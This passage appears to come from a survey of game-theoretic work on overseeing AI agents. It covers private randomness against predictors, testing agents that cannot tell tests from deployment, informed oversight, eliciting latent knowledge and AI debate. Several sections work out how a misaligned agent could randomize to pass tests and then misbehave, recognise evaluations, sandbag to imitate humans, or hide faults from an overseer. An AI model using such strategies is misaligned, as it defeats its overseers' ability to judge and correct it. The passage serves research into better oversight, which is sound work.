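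The agent can avoid the whole loss by tossing a fair coin and showing whichever side comes up. Even an overseer who knows the agent's entire program will then be right only half the time. The coin has to be fair, since an agent that shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses 0.2 units per round on average to an overseer who always predicts heads. The coin also has to be private, because an overseer who sees it land wins every round. The overseer's coin had to be private for the same reason in the test with two graphs.

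### Too few random bits

A program can't generate true randomness by itself, so it may run short of random bits in a long game. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that over n rounds, an agent with fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits can lose at least γ units per round on average. With 75 random bits for 100 rounds, it can lose an average of 0.25 units per round. The result assumes that the overseer has unlimited computing power and knows the agent's strategy, so only the random bits are hidden from it.

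1. The overseer lists every way the agent's random bits could have come out, and the moves that would follow from each.
2. In each round, the overseer predicts the move that is most common among the remaining possibilities.
3. After seeing the agent's actual move, the overseer crosses out the possibilities that don't fit.

If a fraction p of the remaining possibilities agree on the next move, the overseer expects to win 2p − 1 units. The move also reveals some of the agent's random bits. Budinich and Fortnow show that the expected winnings and the expected number of bits revealed add up to at least 1 per round, or n over the whole game. The agent has only n(1 − γ) bits to reveal, so the overseer expects to win at least nγ units. For example, suppose an agent tosses a coin in each of the first two rounds and then repeats those two moves. It will break even on average in the first two rounds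 and lose the next two, for an average loss of 0.5 units per round.

An agent needs fewer random bits if later rounds matter less. If each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, 44 bits are enough for an endless game. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, an overseer who predicted every move after those bits ran out would gain less than 0.1 units in total.

### Randomness that only looks real

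Listing every possibility takes exponential time, so a realistic overseer may not be able to do it. The agent can then use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

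Budinich and Fortnow assume that both players must run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They prove that the players can then come very close to an equilibrium with far fewer than n random bits, such as √n, exactly when one-way functions exist. This benefits the less capable party most, because it needs only enough computing power to run the generator. An overseer with much more, but still polynomial, time can't predict the output as long as the seed stays secret.

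*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the analysis to other games. If a single round of a two-player zero-sum game requires at least β random bits from a player, then every exact equilibrium of the n-round game requires at least nβ. The same holds for any game whose equilibria all give each player only the minimum payoff that the others could force on them.

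The requirement disappears in many games where the players have something to gain from each other. Hubáček and colleagues add two moves to matching pennies: "cooperate", which gives each player 3 units if both choose it, and "punish", which holds the other player to −3 at best. The players can agree to cooperate until the last round and then toss coins, for an average of 0 in that round. A player who breaks the agreement gains 3 units at once, but then loses at least 3 because the other player punishes them in every remaining round. Each player therefore needs only one random bit, however long the game lasts. In general, a fixed number of bits is enough if every player has some one-round equilibrium that gives them more than the minimum, and some pattern of moves gives everyone at least the minimum.

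Hubáček and colleagues also show that, without one-way functions, an efficient overseer could work out the agent's seed from its past moves and then predict the next one. Their theorem covers any two-player zero-sum game in which no move is always at least as good as the others, and any efficient agent whose number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The guaranteed gain may be small, because the proof relies on the overseer beating the agent in just one round. How much more an efficient overseer could win is an open question.

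### Limited memory

An overseer with unlimited computing power but little memory can't keep track of all the sequences of moves the agent might make. Game theorists model limited memory with finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the machine's next state depends on its current state and the opponent's last move.

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) studies infinitely repeated zero-sum games in which each player secretly picks an automaton at random before play begins. Suppose the agent's automaton can have up to n states and the overseer's can have more. Ben-Porath proved that as n grows, the average payoff approaches that of a single round between unrestricted players, as long as the logarithm of the overseer's number of states grows more slowly than n. In matching pennies, the agent's average loss therefore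 approaches zero even if the overseer has n¹⁰ states.

The agent only has to toss n coins at the start and repeat the resulting sequence forever. An overseer with enough memory could observe one full cycle and win every round after that, but remembering n tosses takes about 2ⁿ states, one for each possible sequence. Ben-Porath shows that an overseer's automaton, started from any of its states, does well against only an exponentially small share of the possible sequences. So unless it has exponentially many states, it does badly against most sequences.

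*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that in matching pennies, an overseer can effectively predict an agent with k states once the overseer has about 2ᵏ states. For a 20-state agent, that is about a million. An overseer with about 1.999ᵏ states already wins nearly every round, so the advantage doesn't appear suddenly at 2ᵏ. The theorem describes what happens as k grows without limit, so a million is only a rough guide. The paper leaves open how many rounds the overseer needs before its predictions become accurate.

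Limited memory can even help both players when their interests are not opposed. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play repeatedly and know which round is the last, each has a reason to betray the other in that round. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that cooperation becomes possible if the players' automata are limited in size. Ben-Porath notes that this holds even if the limit is very large.

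### When being predictable helps

An agent can also gain from being predictable if the overseer would otherwise not trust it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is thinking of letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. If the company instructs the AI to cooperate, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it instructs the AI to steal, Alice loses her savings and the company gains $150,000. If Alice refuses, nobody gains or loses anything. Alice expects the company to steal, so she refuses.

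The company then shares enough of the AI's source code for Alice to simulate it. For $7,000, she can find out what it will do before she decides. She might save the money and trust the company blindly, but if she always did, the company would steal. In the equilibrium where they do business, both choose at random:

- The company steals with probability 0.07. Trusting blindly then has an expected loss from theft of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, the same as the price of a simulation, so Alice is indifferent between the two.
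- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Stealing then brings the company an average of $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating.

Alice and the company are both better off because Alice can predict the AI. She expects to gain $16,250, and the company expects to gain $25,000. If simulation were cheaper, the company would steal less often, but Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, since that makes the company indifferent between stealing and not stealing. If it cost $2,000, the company would steal with probability 0.02 and Alice would expect to gain $22,500. If it cost $20,000, she would expect to gain nothing.

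Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any "generalised trust game", an equilibrium that is better for both players becomes possible if simulation takes few enough resources. In such a game, both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could commit to a move in advance. The theorem also requires that when the simulator has several equally good replies to a move, the simulated player doesn't mind which one is chosen. It doesn't guarantee that the players will reach the better equilibrium. Alice's game, for example, still has another equilibrium, in which the company usually steals and she refuses without simulating.

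In this model, the simulation reveals the AI's actual move, even if the AI chooses it by tossing a coin. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) instead considers agents that can randomise in ways a simulation can't predict. Suppose Alice can learn the AI's probability of stealing for free, but not what it will do this time. She gains on average from trusting the AI as long as that probability is below 0.2. The company can therefore set the probability just below 0.2 and expect almost 0.8 × $25,000 + 0.2 × $150,000 = $50,000, while Alice expects almost nothing. Private randomness, which protected the agent in matching pennies, here lets the company take nearly all of Alice's gain.

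### When prediction does harm

Simulation can also benefit the agent at the overseer's expense. Kovařík and colleagues give a game with these payoffs, where the overseer is the one who can simulate:

| Overseer's move | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Overseer 0, agent 3 | Overseer 1, agent 2 |
| Down | Overseer 2, agent 1 | Overseer 0, agent 0 |

Without simulation, the overseer plays Down and the agent plays Left, so the overseer gets 2 and the agent gets 1. If the agent knows the overseer will simulate it, the agent can play Right instead. The overseer's best reply is then Up, which gives the overseer 1 and the agent 2. The agent gains for the same reason as the firm whose rival could see its output before choosing. The overseer would be better off if it couldn't simulate the agent, even if simulation used no resources.

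Prediction hurts both sides when their cooperation depends on a secret. In another of the paper's examples, two partners can start a business that earns each 100 units. The first partner protects the profits with a four-letter password. The second could gain 100 more by guessing it, but would go to jail for a wrong guess. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worthwhile, so the partnership is safe. But if the second partner could easily simulate the first's choice of password, the second would steal the money. The first partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business.

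In a zero-sum game, being able to simulate the agent never hurts the overseer or helps the agent. For other games, Kovařík and colleagues prove that finding out whether simulation would help is computationally hard in general. They also note that simulation might not work in practice, because the agent's owner might supply fake source code or change the code later, and the agent might be able to tell whether it is in a simulation.

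### Tests that look like real use

Developers face this last problem whenever they test an AI agent before deploying it. An agent with bad aims could behave well in every test and misbehave afterwards. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses what an overseer can learn if only the overseer knows which episodes are tests.

In their model, the agent is either aligned with the overseer or misaligned, and it chooses between a good action and a bad one. The overseer tests it N times, then decides whether to deploy it. Each test looks exactly like deployment, and the agent remembers nothing from one episode to the next. A developer could arrange this by running copies of the agent from the same starting point. In deployment, a misaligned agent gains R units from the bad action and loses 1 from the good action. It cares about its actions in tests only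 because they affect whether the overseer deploys it.

Suppose the overseer deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in every test. If a misaligned agent always behaves well, the overseer deploys it, and it loses 1. If it always behaves badly, the overseer never deploys it. Its only chance of a gain is to choose at random in each episode, hoping to pass every test and then take the bad action in deployment. If it takes the good action with probability g, it expects

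gᴺ × [R(1 − g) − g],

which is highest when g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). If R is 4, the results are:

| Tests | Good action in each episode | Misaligned agent passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 73% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |

More tests make the agent behave better in each one, but also make it much more likely to fail at least one. If half of all agents are misaligned, an agent that passes ten tests has only a 4 per cent chance of being misaligned. A misaligned agent that passes all ten will take the good action 73 per cent of the time afterwards, because it can't tell that the tests are over.

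With R at 4, a misaligned agent will never take the good action more than 80 per cent of the time, because beyond that it would prefer not to be deployed. Whether the overseer should deploy such an agent depends on how much the good action is worth. Suppose the bad action loses the overseer 1 unit. If the good action gains only 0.2, the overseer gains on average only when the agent takes it more than 83 per cent of the time, so the best policy is to screen out every misaligned agent. If the good action gains 1 unit, deploying an agent that takes it 80 per cent of the time gains the overseer 0.6 on average.

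To get that 0.6, the overseer has to commit in advance to deploying only agents that behave well in nearly 80 per cent of many tests. If half of all agents are misaligned, the overseer's average gain approaches 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Without a binding commitment, it can't exceed 0.5, the gain from deploying only aligned agents. An overseer who found misaligned agents worth deploying would deploy them whatever their test results, so they would have no reason to behave well.

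Hiding the number of tests is less effective than erasing the agent's memory, because it only works if the overseer can commit to a random number of tests. With that commitment, the overseer can do equally well in the long run, even if the agent remembers every test. Without it, the tests are useless. If there is a last episode in which deployment could happen, an agent that reaches it knows it is no longer being tested, so a misaligned agent will misbehave. An overseer with serious doubts about the agent would therefore not deploy it in that episode. The previous episode then becomes the last possible one, and the same reasoning applies to it.

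### Agents that recognise tests

Chen and colleagues assume in their model that the overseer can create realistic tests and correctly judge the agent's behaviour in each one. They doubt that the overseer can judge behaviour correctly in long and complicated tasks, which may be the most valuable. They also assume that the agent understands how the testing works and cares only about what it does in deployment.

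Chen and colleagues prove that even imperfectly disguised tests will expose nearly every misaligned agent, if there are enough of them and each clue the agent might see in deployment also appears in tests with a probability that stays above some fixed minimum. Suppose an agent with R = 4 notices a clue that is always present in deployment but appears in only 10 per cent of tests. When the clue is missing, the agent knows it is being tested and can safely behave well. A calculation like the earlier one shows that it will pass 100 of these tests about 5 per cent of the time, so they are roughly as informative as 10 perfectly disguised tests. If the clue never appeared in tests, the agent would pass them all and then misbehave in deployment.

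Evaluators have found that recent language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test. These findings weaken the case for relying on a few tests, but they don't show that testing is futile. By the theorem, whether testing is useful depends on how often a model mistakes a test for real use, and a model that usually recognises tests may still make that mistake. Recognising a test also doesn't show that the model would behave differently outside it.

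The overseer may also know something about people that the agent gets wrong. *Capability Inversion* (Gans, 2025) analyses tests that distinguish humans from AI systems. An AI system can imitate human limitations by underperforming, but it has to know what those limitations are. Gans shows that a system that greatly overestimates human ability in even one area can't reliably pass an optimally designed test, because it will do suspiciously well there.

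### How should a predicted agent choose?

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when someone has already predicted its choice. In a 2021 example by Oesterheld and Conitzer, a buyer may buy one of two closed boxes for $1 or buy nothing. The seller has already predicted the buyer's decision, with 75 per cent accuracy, and has put $3 in each box the buyer was not expected to buy.

Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results. The contents of the boxes are fixed, so buying a box can't change them. At least one box must contain $3, since the seller can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both. The buyer must therefore think that at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing the money. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50, so the theory recommends buying it for $1.

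But whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller predicted the choice and left that box empty. The box is worth $0.75 on average, so the buyer loses $0.25 per purchase. An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, and so buys nothing.

This looks like a strong argument against causal decision theory, because the buyer can foresee the loss. Its defenders can reply that a buyer who walks away may be passing up two boxes with $3 in each, and that a friend who could see inside would always advise buying one of them. They can also say that a buyer who notices a preference for one box should take this as a sign that it is empty and switch to the other. But if the seller foresees the switch, the buyer still loses. In practice, the buyer could avoid the loss by tossing a private coin to choose a box, as in matching pennies.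 The buyer would then find the money at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average.

An agent whose behaviour is predicted can also benefit from being willing to do something it will later have no reason to do. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her afterwards. Once in town, he gains nothing by paying. A hitchhiker who considers only the consequences of paying would therefore refuse, and a driver who predicts this leaves him behind. Kovařík and colleagues note that this resembles their trust game, except that the driver's behaviour is fixed, whereas Alice chooses whether to simulate.

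An agent that can't tell tests from deployment faces a similar problem, because whatever leads it to misbehave in deployment would also make it misbehave in tests. Chen and colleagues avoid the dispute by assuming that the agent follows whichever plan looked best before the first test. Both theories are compatible with this assumption, given a suitable way for the agent to form beliefs about which episode it is in.

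## Does an overseer with more computing power always know more?

Two parties with the same data can differ in what they can work out from it. Suppose the agent and the overseer both receive an encrypted message that gives the state, G or H, and only the overseer has enough computing power to decrypt it. The overseer then knows the state and the agent doesn't, just as if only the overseer had received the message. If the agent has learned that 60 per cent of such messages give the state as G, it can average over both possibilities and choose plan C, so the averaging argument still holds.

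In this example, extra computing power works like extra information unless the agent has done some computation that the overseer hasn't repeated.

### Usable information

Mutual information takes no account of computing power. By that measure, the encrypted message carries 0.971 bits about the state for anyone who has a copy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. They start from the set V of prediction methods that a party is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any method in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

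I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The agent's log loss for the state is 0.971 bits with or without the message, so the message gives it no usable information. The message reduces the overseer's loss from 0.971 bits to 0, so the overseer gets 0.971 bits of usable information. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

Under this definition, computation can create information. If the overseer decrypts the message and passes on the plain text, the agent's usable information rises from 0 to 0.971 bits. Mutual information behaves differently, because under a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, processing a message cannot increase its mutual information with the state. Usable information can also exist in only one direction. For example, the input of a one-way function gives an agent usable information about the output, but the output gives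 it none about the input.

Xu and colleagues show that a party whose methods include all of another's can always predict at least as well from the same data. So a stronger overseer should know at least as much as the agent when both have the same data. But the overseer may know less if it lacks the agent's own calculations, which are also data.

### A string that is random only to some

The pseudorandom generators that helped an agent in matching pennies show how much a small piece of data can matter. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in a dataset into a part that an observer with limited time can learn and a part that looks random to that observer. Among all programs that run within the time limit, they pick the one that minimises

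length of the program + average number of bits needed to specify the data, given the program.

The first term is the "epiplexity", or learnable structure, and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Suppose a generator stretches a secret seed of 256 random bits into a string of a million bits. The uncertainty about the string depends on the observer:

| Observer | Uncertainty about the string (bits) |
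|---|---|
| Knows the generator and the seed | 0 |
| Knows the generator, has unlimited time | 256 |
| Knows the generator, has realistic time | About 1,000,000 |

Finzi and colleagues prove the result in the last row for any secure generator, up to a small error. They also prove that the generator's output has almost no epiplexity. The output is effectively noise to an observer with realistic computing time, although a slow machine with the seed can predict every bit.

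A weaker observer may also learn concepts that a stronger one doesn't need. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules repeatedly update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, while a limited one does better to learn which moving shapes the rules produce and how they interact. An overseer who relied on simulation might predict the grid perfectly without learning the concepts a weaker agent uses.

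### Facts the agent finds while choosing

Christiano raised the main objection to the averaging argument himself, in *The informed oversight problem*. While choosing an action, a weaker agent may discover a logical fact about that action that a stronger overseer doesn't find. The overseer is then no longer better informed, so the argument may fail.

Arbital illustrates this with a Sudoku puzzle in which the agent must fill in some of the cells. Its answer is good if those cells are part of a complete solution. The agent finds a complete solution and submits part of it. The overseer is better at Sudoku and can find many solutions, but most of them don't match the agent's answer. The example needs a very large grid with many solutions, since a computer can quickly check any partial answer to an ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle.

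Suppose a good piece is worth 10 units and a bad one 0, and the overseer initially thinks half of all submissions are good. The overseer finds 100 solutions at random, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a given good piece. The overseer has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a match for a good piece and scoring it 10. Otherwise the overseer has learned almost nothing and scores the piece 4.975.

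- A good piece gets an average grade of about 5.025.
- A bad piece gets 4.975.

The agent knows its piece is worth 10, but solving the puzzle raises its expected grade by only 0.05. If the effort of solving it outweighs that gain, the agent will fill in plausible numbers instead. The overseer will eventually notice that most submissions are bad and lower the grades for all of them, including the good ones.

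A plagiarised novel raises the same difficulty, which can be modelled by counting the texts each party looks up (its queries). Suppose the agent opens one of a billion texts and copies it in disguise. The overseer can read a million texts for each one the agent reads, but it doesn't know where to look, so its chance of finding the source is a million in a billion, or 0.1 per cent. That chance depends on how much of the collection the overseer can search, so being a million times faster than the agent helps little. If the agent named its source, the overseer would need to read only one text.

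### Proofs of goodness and proofs of badness

The Sudoku agent can prove that its answer is good by attaching the complete solution, which the overseer can check immediately. If the overseer gives 10 for a piece with a valid solution attached and 0 for anything else, solving the puzzle is worth up to 10 units of effort to the agent. The agent still knows something the overseer couldn't have found alone, but it now has a reason to reveal it.

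An honest novelist has no short proof that a book is original, because proving it would mean checking the book against all billion texts. Copying can be proved briefly by pointing to the source, but an agent that has copied a book has no reason to reveal it.

Arbital gives two examples, both using a one-way function, that differ in whether the agent can prove that a string is good. In the first, a string is good if the function produces it from some input that begins with 111. The agent can choose such an input, compute the string and reveal the input as proof. In the second, a string is good if no short input beginning with 111 produces it. The agent is supposed to pick a string at random, but the overseer can't tell whether it did, and revealing an input can only prove that the string is bad.

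One attempted solution to the second example is to make the agent choose its string by a provably random procedure. According to Arbital, this doesn't seem to extend to very different problems. A comment on the same page adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to get the arguments against an action as well as for it.

### Paying the agent to explain itself

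Christiano considered having the agent submit an explanation with its action and rewarding it for the overseer's approval plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the overseer's approval. The person who wrote the comment on proofs says in another comment that it also goes wrong because an agent that picks its own action will pick one with a lot to explain.

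A single example can show both faults. Suppose each unit of relevant information in an explanation earns w points, and the agent has these options:

| Option | Approval | Units of information | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay, explained | 6 | 1 | 6 + w |
| Copied essay, unexplained | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Copied essay, source revealed | 0 | 1 | w |
| Needlessly complicated essay, explained | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2w |

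The original essay beats the unexplained copy only if w is above 3, and it beats the complicated essay only if w is below 3, so no value of w makes the original essay the agent's best choice.

The overseer could instead reward one system for choosing the action and another for explaining it. The second system would gain nothing from a higher grade for the action and could not influence which action the first one picks. But it might not know what the first one knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites research in which models explained their own computations better than other models could, which suggests that an outside explainer would be at a disadvantage.

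### An overseer who knows whatever a computation knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to state exactly what an overseer would need to know. He starts by attributing beliefs to a computation in any reasonable way. For example, if a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, it in some sense "knows" that the number is prime. The overseer's beliefs are their answers to questions.

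The overseer can't be expected to have a more accurate belief about everything, because even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead asks whom a third party would trust. Let 𝔼 stand for the third party's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those attributed to C. The overseer "dominates" C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

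𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose the overseer gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of working and the agent gives it 20 per cent. A third party who hears both figures and thinks the overseer dominates the agent will also say 70 per cent, because they assume the overseer has already allowed for whatever made the agent doubtful. Dominance in this sense means being better informed about logical facts too. If the agent designed a computer with a working back door, a dominant overseer would know about it.

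No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so Christiano asks for a family of overseers, each slightly more powerful than the computation it must dominate. A family that succeeds for every computation is "universal". He discusses several kinds of computation that would be hard to dominate, most of which find a method by searching for whatever predicts past data well:

- If the method makes deductions from a set of rules, the overseer can check that the rules fit the data and then follow the deductions.
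- If the method simulates a room atom by atom, the overseer also has to work out which arrangements of atoms correspond to facts about the people in it.
- If the method fills in a large table of numbers by an unfamiliar procedure, the overseer may see that its predictions are good without knowing what most of the numbers mean or whether to trust them.

Christiano hoped that an overseer could handle the last kind by searching for an interpretation that explained both the table's structure and its success, but he called this discussion "pretty speculative". He didn't think any of his practical proposals would be universal without additional mechanisms. Whether an overseer counts as universal depends on the third party, because the overseer has to know every fact the third party knows. The definition describes what a solution to informed oversight would achieve, but doesn't show that one exists.

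### Asking a model what it already knows

A narrower aim is to extract the agent's knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, so its developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

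They could train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The training questions would come from simple situations in which people are sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has inferred. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can judge the situation correctly, so the training data can't distinguish them. When the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, only the direct translator reports it.

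Human mistakes make the problem worse because training would then favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 training examples and get ten wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 on solving the problem or understanding why it is hard. Researchers are still working on it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying reliability, telling it how reliable each one is, and then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This assumes that the model can extend the pattern beyond the evaluators it was trained with.

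Experiments suggest that models often contain knowledge that their answers don't express. *Split Personality Training* describes research by Mallen and Belrose in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers as it runs, could recover the right answers from models that gave wrong ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that models can estimate whether their answers are correct, and that these estimates improve as models get larger. It also cites probes that found signs of truth inside a model without human labels. However, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use facts that they denied knowing, so a model's own account of its knowledge may be incomplete.

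Researchers can confirm that a probe has found the truth only on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a probe that tracks the truth will usually agree with one that tracks what well-informed people believe, so the two are hard to tell apart, as with the two reporters. The experiments therefore support the idea that latent knowledge exists, but they don't show that anyone can read it reliably on the questions where the overseer most needs it.

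### Paying a rival to find faults

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI system earns its reward by exposing faults in the first one's answer, and a person judges between them. The second system therefore has a reason to supply the arguments against an action. The judge also has less to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The dispute might narrow to a single function, then to one step in that function, and finally to which version of a software library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

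The rival still has to find the fault. If it sees only a finished novel, it has no better chance than the overseer of finding the source among a billion texts. In his 2019 post, Christiano considered rivals that can inspect a record of the agent's computation. The record would help if they could understand it.

Seeing every step of an argument may not be enough either. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this "obfuscated arguments problem".

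Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, must choose a range to dispute, and she then divides that range in the same way. Both know that at least one of her claims is false, but neither can tell which.

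### Arguments too expensive to check

An earlier method avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but this works for fewer problems and loses much of the saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task instead:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob states how likely the smaller claims are to be true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
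4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's errors, and only if she gets their direction right. Suppose she makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument with a fault that nobody can find.

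Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can match Alice on average with somewhat more computation than she uses. But their bound on his computation grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims. It includes a factor of 64 for two claims and 2³⁰, or about a billion, for ten. They corrected the main theorem in July 2026 after finding an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

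An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of winning when she is right. If her only argument fails whenever a single step is wrong, Bob can defeat it by doubting many steps a little, even if every step is true. The protocol rejects such arguments because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones.

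*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or dispute one of her smaller claims. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a question support her view.

- If she claims 66 supporting papers and the majority is actually against her, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one by picking a paper at random.
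- If she claims only 50, a single false claim could reverse the majority. Picking at random might give Bob only a 1 in 50 chance, but he can win by pointing out how sensitive the argument is.

The saving grows when the debate has several levels. Suppose each claim divides into 99 smaller ones over three levels, giving 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at each level, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. About 190 debates would then expose a dishonest Alice 95 per cent of the time.

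With enough repetition, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to every individual question. The earlier protocol guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy there depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on this class of problems if its only information about human judgment comes from individual verdicts. To handle more sensitive arguments, researchers would have to assume more about how people judge, such as how their verdicts on related questions are connected.

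The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if efficient debate can settle a question, a judge can decide it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. A problem a thousand times larger would add about ten bits, multiplied by some constant. This bound doesn't cover the effort the debaters need to find the faults.

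### Debate in practice

Experiments have mostly tested judges who know less than the debaters. These judges are in a harder position than a stronger overseer who has missed a particular fact. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate works well when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, because they quote the relevant passages. In those experiments, it could beat "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The gains were smaller when researchers tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge's difficulty is more often a lack of ability.

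Results from 2026 are more encouraging but still mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate helps weak judges in subjects with verifiable answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that training with debate makes models less likely to exploit faults in the grading when another AI system provides the feedback. The benefit may depend on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues found that debate led humans to correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI models. This matters for training because developers often use AI judges, as people are too slow to grade every answer.
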